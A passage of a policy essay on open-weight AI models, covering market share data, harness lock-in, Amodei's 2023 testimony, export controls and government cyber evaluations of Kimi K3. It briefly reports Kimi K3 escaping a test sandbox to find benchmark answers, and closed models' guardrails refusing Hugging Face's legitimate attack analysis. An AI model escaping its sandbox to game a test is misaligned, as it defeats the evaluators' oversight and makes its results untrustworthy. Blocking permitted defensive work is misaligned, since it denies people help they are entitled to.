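The 4% figure appears to come from Nagle and Yue, who studied the same platform from May to September 2025, when open models handled only about a fifth of the tokens. In *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Shrivastava (2026) distinguishes the two periods when describing Mozilla's report. The Open Source Initiative likewise pairs 4% of revenue with 20% of tokens.

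Nagle and Yue also found that closed models cost six times as much on average, which is enough to explain the 4%. If closed models handle 80 of every 100 tokens at six cents each and open models handle 20 at one cent each, closed models bring in 480 cents and open models 20, which is 4% of the total. If open models handled a third of the tokens at the same prices, they would collect nearly 8%.

The low share of revenue is therefore mostly a result of low prices, which are good for users. Any company with the right equipment can host an open model, so hosts compete and none of them can charge much more than the computing costs. A customer who switches and pays a sixth as much has escaped some of a closed developer's power, even though the switch adds little to the open share of revenue. Low prices are a problem, however, for whoever has to pay to train the next open model.

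"The world's AI work" is a larger overstatement. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models. Their data also leaves out subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, and open models that people run on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data for their study because the platform has a limited range of models and users.

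Tokens are also an odd measure of work, because a programming assistant may use an enormous number of them on one task. By June 2026 the five models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were all open-weight, according to Shrivastava, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together still handled nearly half of the requests.

The numbers have also become less accurate with repetition. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, wrote in Fortune (2026) that open models grew from 1–2% of tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025. In Aubakirova and colleagues' study, those figures match the growth of Chinese open models alone.

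Nagle and Yue's research on the same platform offers sounder evidence on the question Slater and Masiello left open. Open models have become good enough for many purposes. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that they reached about 90% of closed models' performance on release and usually closed the gap within 13 weeks. Yet users often paid more for a closed model when an open one did better on the benchmarks, even though, as Nagle pointed out, the platform attracts people who want to swap models. Nagle and Yue suggest switching costs, trust in familiar brands and wariness of foreign models as possible reasons, but could not separate their effects.

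### Whether power is moving to the harness

Krikorian argues that power now lies in the harness, the software around a model that determines what it can access, remember and do. One developer can use an open model to build a scam-call operation, while another uses the same model to build a nurse-advice hotline. As models become cheaper and easier to exchange, Krikorian expects the owner of the harness to have the advantage, much as tractor manufacturers kept control of the software in machines that farmers had bought. A company whose AI assistant has stored years of its correspondence in a closed format may find it very hard to switch to another assistant.

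Krikorian therefore advises developers to build on open harnesses, store the assistant's memory in a portable format, and keep a second model ready. This is good advice even if the wider argument is wrong. Krikorian blames closed harnesses for the 4% figure, but the OpenRouter data cannot show this because it excludes subscription products, which would bring in most of the revenue from a closed harness.

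Shrivastava describes better evidence from Mozilla's report. An independent harness once beat an AI laboratory's own harness by almost 22 percentage points on a programming benchmark, so the harness matters. Within two months, the laboratory had tuned its harness to its latest model and overtaken the best outside alternative. That supports the fear that laboratories will dominate this layer as well. It also counts against the idea that models are becoming interchangeable, because the laboratory won by fitting its harness to a particular model.

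In Mozilla's survey of developers, 73% of organizations with more than 1,000 employees that adopted closed models got them into production, compared with 57% of those that adopted open models. At small companies the rates were almost equal. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, reports that developers who gave up on open models most often blamed integration, maintenance and operational complexity. Large companies can buy help with closed models, while the equivalent support for open ones is less mature. They may therefore be paying for closed models as much for convenience as because of lock-in.

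### What stays concentrated

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) examine models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. They find that open models offer some transparency and let people reuse and extend them, but that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI. They add that companies often use the language of openness in ways that make this concentration worse.

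Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, restated the case in an interview published by the AI Now Institute. In *Open Source*, Whittaker (2026) argues that even an open model needs huge amounts of data, labour and infrastructure, and that releasing it does nothing about the large companies' distribution networks or their ability to set standards.

Kimi K3 fits this description well. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, far too much for a laptop, so most users will have to rent access. Willison found seven companies offering it through OpenRouter at release, most at Moonshot's own price. Users gained a choice of supplier, but at first they saved little by switching.

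The argument is weaker for small models. Signal itself uses an open one that runs entirely on the user's phone and finds faces in photographs so that people can blur them. Half of the downloads Longpre and colleagues counted in 2025 were of models with about 406 million parameters or fewer. Models this small can run without a data center, though someone still has to train them.

Several of these positions are compatible because they concern different layers of the industry. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) describe AI as a stack of components, from computing power to labour, with different parties controlling each. Chinese developers can overtake American ones in downloads while a few companies still own most of the computing power. Slater and Masiello's hopes for public computing are also consistent with Widder and colleagues' finding, which is about openness alone.

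Krikorian's claim that models are becoming interchangeable conflicts with the others. If a school can swap K3 for OLMo without consequence, it hardly matters who leads the download rankings. But Kaffee and Longpre believe that widely used models shape which languages work well and which cultural assumptions spread. Jasser's protest app also suggests that who leads could matter a lot, and OpenRouter's customers evidently do not treat models as interchangeable.

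Writers also disagree about what developers can achieve by choosing open tools. Krikorian cites the web as a hopeful precedent because developers chose the open standards HTML and HTTP over closed services such as AOL. Slater and Masiello take a warning from the same history, because the browser market became concentrated even though the underlying standards stayed open. That favors Whittaker's view that open technology alone does not loosen a large company's hold on distribution.

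An open model can still protect a single customer from losing access. According to Shrivastava, a US export-control order in June 2026 made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for about 20 days, and organizations that relied on them could do nothing about it. A hospital running an open model on its own servers would have kept working, but this would not have reduced Anthropic's power.

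## Whether open models can be controlled after release

A developer can shut down a closed model after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but nobody can disable a copy of an open model that a criminal has downloaded. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department had required a licence before any foreign person could access Anthropic's two models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide.

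### What Amodei told the Senate

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that a company running its own model can moderate how people use it, revoke a user's access or change what the model will do. After an uncontrolled release, he said, "It's entirely out of your hands." Tech Policy Press published the exchange in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023).

The argument is stronger when combined with another point he made that day. He wanted developers to test models before release, but he expected the tests to miss a dangerous model at least once, so he also wanted a way to recall models. Nobody can recall published weights, which makes a mistake in testing permanent. Users can also remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, and the developer may never learn of misuse.

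In August, after Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights, the model drew scrutiny because it had escaped a test sandbox, a sealed-off environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot could change its own service and its next model, but not the copies that other people had downloaded.

In the best-known line of his testimony, Amodei said that open models were going down "a very dangerous path". Senator Blumenthal's office quoted it in a summary of the hearing, and Krikorian repeated it three years later. His warning was about where larger and larger open models would lead. He told the senators that small and medium-sized models were fine and that even the largest ones released by then posed relatively limited risks.

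Amodei's main worry in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) was biological attacks. He reported that Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply the specialist knowledge that such an attack requires. The models of the time supplied some of it, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that within two to three years models might supply all of it if developers did not add safeguards. He described the findings only in very general terms, so the public had to take them largely on trust. The testimony mentions open models in a single sentence, which also lists building or stealing a powerful model as ways for attackers to get one.

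The other two witnesses shared his concern. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested making developers liable for what they release, a remedy that does not depend on recalling anything. He said a warning on the packet would not excuse a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets. Liability might make an American company more careful, but it would be much harder to enforce against a developer in Beijing.

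### Anthropic's position in 2026

Anthropic published a statement by Amodei in July 2026. According to Quartz (2026), the company had come under pressure for refusing to sign an industry letter supporting open models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning them, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, which could happen whether or not anyone publishes model weights. His second concern is misuse, where he still thinks open models may be riskier, for the same reasons as in 2023. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China, stop Chinese companies from training models on American models' outputs at industrial scale, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He adds that the testing would have to be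 global to work, so China would need to take part.

This is less permissive than "no ban" suggests. In 2023 Amodei wanted models to pass such tests before deployment. If that rule applied now, a model that failed would in effect be banned from release. The 2026 statement does not specify what should happen after a failure. The developer of a closed model might add monitoring or limit access to trusted customers. Those remedies aren't available once anyone can download the weights, so the same test would probably be harder for open models to pass.

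### Krikorian's reply

Four days after Amodei's statement, Krikorian answered the 2023 testimony in Tech Policy Press. He argues that the power to revoke access is a term in the contract between a company and its customers, not a feature of the model, and that the people Amodei worries about "were never customers". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot are mostly outside Washington's reach. There is also no single kill switch, because Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, many of which run on a laptop.

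Krikorian is right that an American rule cannot withdraw a model people have already downloaded, and that restricting American developers would leave Chinese developers free to continue. But some attackers have been customers of the companies whose models they used. In *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026), a Tech Policy Press podcast, Hendrix recalled that Anthropic had disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude.

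While a company keeps a model closed, people can use it only through the company or one of its partners, unless they steal the weights. The company can therefore revoke access for every legitimate user and every attacker who signs up. Only when it publishes the weights is it limited to revoking access for its own customers, so that limit can't be a reason why publishing them makes no difference.

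Most of the two million existing models are of little use to an attacker, so their existence does not settle the question either. It matters more whether the next release can do something dangerous that the earlier ones could not.

Krikorian also says the loudest safety arguments came around the time models became cheap, but adds that this doesn't prove a conspiracy. By his own account, though, Amodei was making the argument in 2023, well before Chinese open models threatened Anthropic's prices.

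### What Kimi K3 added

The UK's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), compares K3 with leading American models and with GLM-5.2, which until then had the strongest cyber skills of any open model.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
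|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Overall score for developing attacks from known browser flaws | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws (of 41) for which the model gained the most serious kind of control | – | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models did so in six or seven. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours, but the network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone gives it initial access and directs it to.

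K3 was well behind the best closed models but clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, the open model that preceded it. Its release gave anyone who had the necessary hardware some capabilities that GLM-5.2 had not offered.

The gap in scores between K3 and the American models is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker may get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but those safeguards are active in the public versions.

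### The July letter and its signatories

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the letter that Anthropic declined to sign. It is dated 24 July, when Washington was debating how to respond to K3. Krikorian counted 35 companies as signatories, and the list has since grown to more than 250 organizations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Krikorian discloses that Mozilla also signed.

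Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models. NVIDIA and AMD sell chips that run them, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, and Together AI and Fireworks AI charge for hosting. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz back startups that would rather not pay closed-model prices. On the July podcast, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations interpreted the letter as the rest of the industry's attempt to counterbalance Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. That can't be the whole explanation, since Google and OpenAI signed it. Anthropic's refusal also fits its commercial interest, because cheap open models compete with Claude.

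The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Their main security claim is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that if many teams can examine a model, more people will find its flaws and develop safeguards, as happened with open-source software.

An incident at Hugging Face earlier that month illustrated the first claim. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems during an internal test, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models. The models' guardrails could not distinguish investigating an attack from launching one and blocked the work, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

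Few victims could have done this. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher and the podcast's other guest, pointed out that Hugging Face already had the equipment to run almost any open model at full size. Giving defenders better access might also have solved the problem without publishing any weights. Anthropic had earlier restricted its Mythos model to organizations it trusted, so they could use it to strengthen their defenses.

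The comparison with open-source software is weaker because the owner of a web server normally wants to install the repair when somebody finds a flaw, while a criminal who uses an open model has good reason to keep the version with flawed safeguards.

Nguyen expects criminals to benefit first, because a company must defend everything it owns while an attacker needs only one way in. Amodei makes a similar point about biology, where designing and distributing a vaccine can take years. He argues that testing should settle whether attackers have the advantage before a model is released, and doesn't claim that they always will. The Hugging Face case shows that open models can help a defender, but one case can't show which side gains more.

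### What Washington considered and what it did

On the podcast, Webster listed the measures against Chinese models that officials were reportedly debating. The government could put the developers on the Entity List, but that list restricts exports to foreign companies, and these models are coming into the United States. It could ban transactions with foreign technology services, which might stop Americans from using Moonshot's own service but perhaps not from using a downloaded copy. It could also pressure app stores under the law written for TikTok, impose sanctions, or simply warn businesses of security risks. Webster thought he could probably still run a model in his garage even under sanctions.

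Amodei opposed a ban on American businesses using these models because the attackers he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Krikorian agrees with him on this point.

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put the developers on the Entity List or imposed a general ban. Zhou describes a more selective response that includes procurement bans, technical defenses at American AI companies and support for American open models.

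In November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to computing power instead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators now need a licence to use advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule does nothing about K3, but it could make K3's successors harder to train. Washington therefore has more power over the developers than Krikorian suggests, although enforcement is difficult. In July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned NVIDIA chips.

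### What might lead China to restrict releases

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing model weights, and asks what might make it want to. In a speech that July, Xi Jinping called for both "open source and openness" and "security and controllability". Many people took the first phrase as an endorsement, but Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

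Webster considers four possible reasons for a change:

- **Dissent.** Webster thinks this is unlikely. Dissidents would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor users, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.
- **Cyberattacks.** Officials might act if criminals or foreign states could use a Chinese model to damage Chinese systems, or if an attack elsewhere hurt China's reputation. But the country was already vulnerable to American hackers, and an attacker also needs expertise and computing power.
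- **Biological or chemical weapons.** A proof of concept could alarm China's leaders. They might still prefer targeted measures, such as keeping key information out of the training data, to a ban on open releases.
- **Following behind.** If the leading Chinese models are about six months behind the American ones, new dangers should appear in America first. Officials may believe they would have time to block a release.

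Webster wrote after the two to three years in Amodei's 2023 forecast had passed, and still treated a biological proof of concept as something that might happen. This does not refute the forecast, which was about what models could do, not whether anyone would use them for an attack.

The last reason is the least reassuring for everyone else. It closely resembles NTIA's plan to watch closed models for early warning, and it works only if the weights people have already downloaded lack the dangerous ability. Nguyen doubts the two governments will agree on anything about open models until a major incident forces them to.

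Companies may also stop publishing weights for business reasons. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, and Webster thinks it probably did so to attract customers to its cloud service. It published weights again with Qwen 3.8. Webster also suspects that foreigners' constant speculation about a crackdown reflects their own expectations more than Chinese politics.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

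How much warning time followers have depends on what one measures. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Moonshot's new model, K3.1 Pro, scored 65.7% in October 2026, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%, so the gap had almost disappeared on this test. On cyberattacks, Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

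Moonshot tried to preserve some of that second gap. The model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to train it for hacking. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

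Keeping dangerous material out of training is a more promising safeguard for an open model than a refusal, which only holds back what the model has already learned. In 2023 Amodei challenged supporters of open release to find protections that are harder to circumvent, and this is one attempt.

Moonshot measured the removal's effect with an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal and 33.3% for K3, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Maier calls the effect measurable but limited. Programming skill is probably part of the reason, since attackers and ordinary programmers need much of the same knowledge.

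Moonshot published the weights in early November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as saying it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard measures marginal risk against closed models, a baseline that shifts as those models change. It treats a closed model monitored by its developer as equivalent to an open model that nobody monitors.

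One company's restraint also doesn't bind other companies. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks, so an attacker could use that model instead. A government rule could cover both companies. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for public comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. The rule's effect on models like these will depend on how the final version treats published weights.
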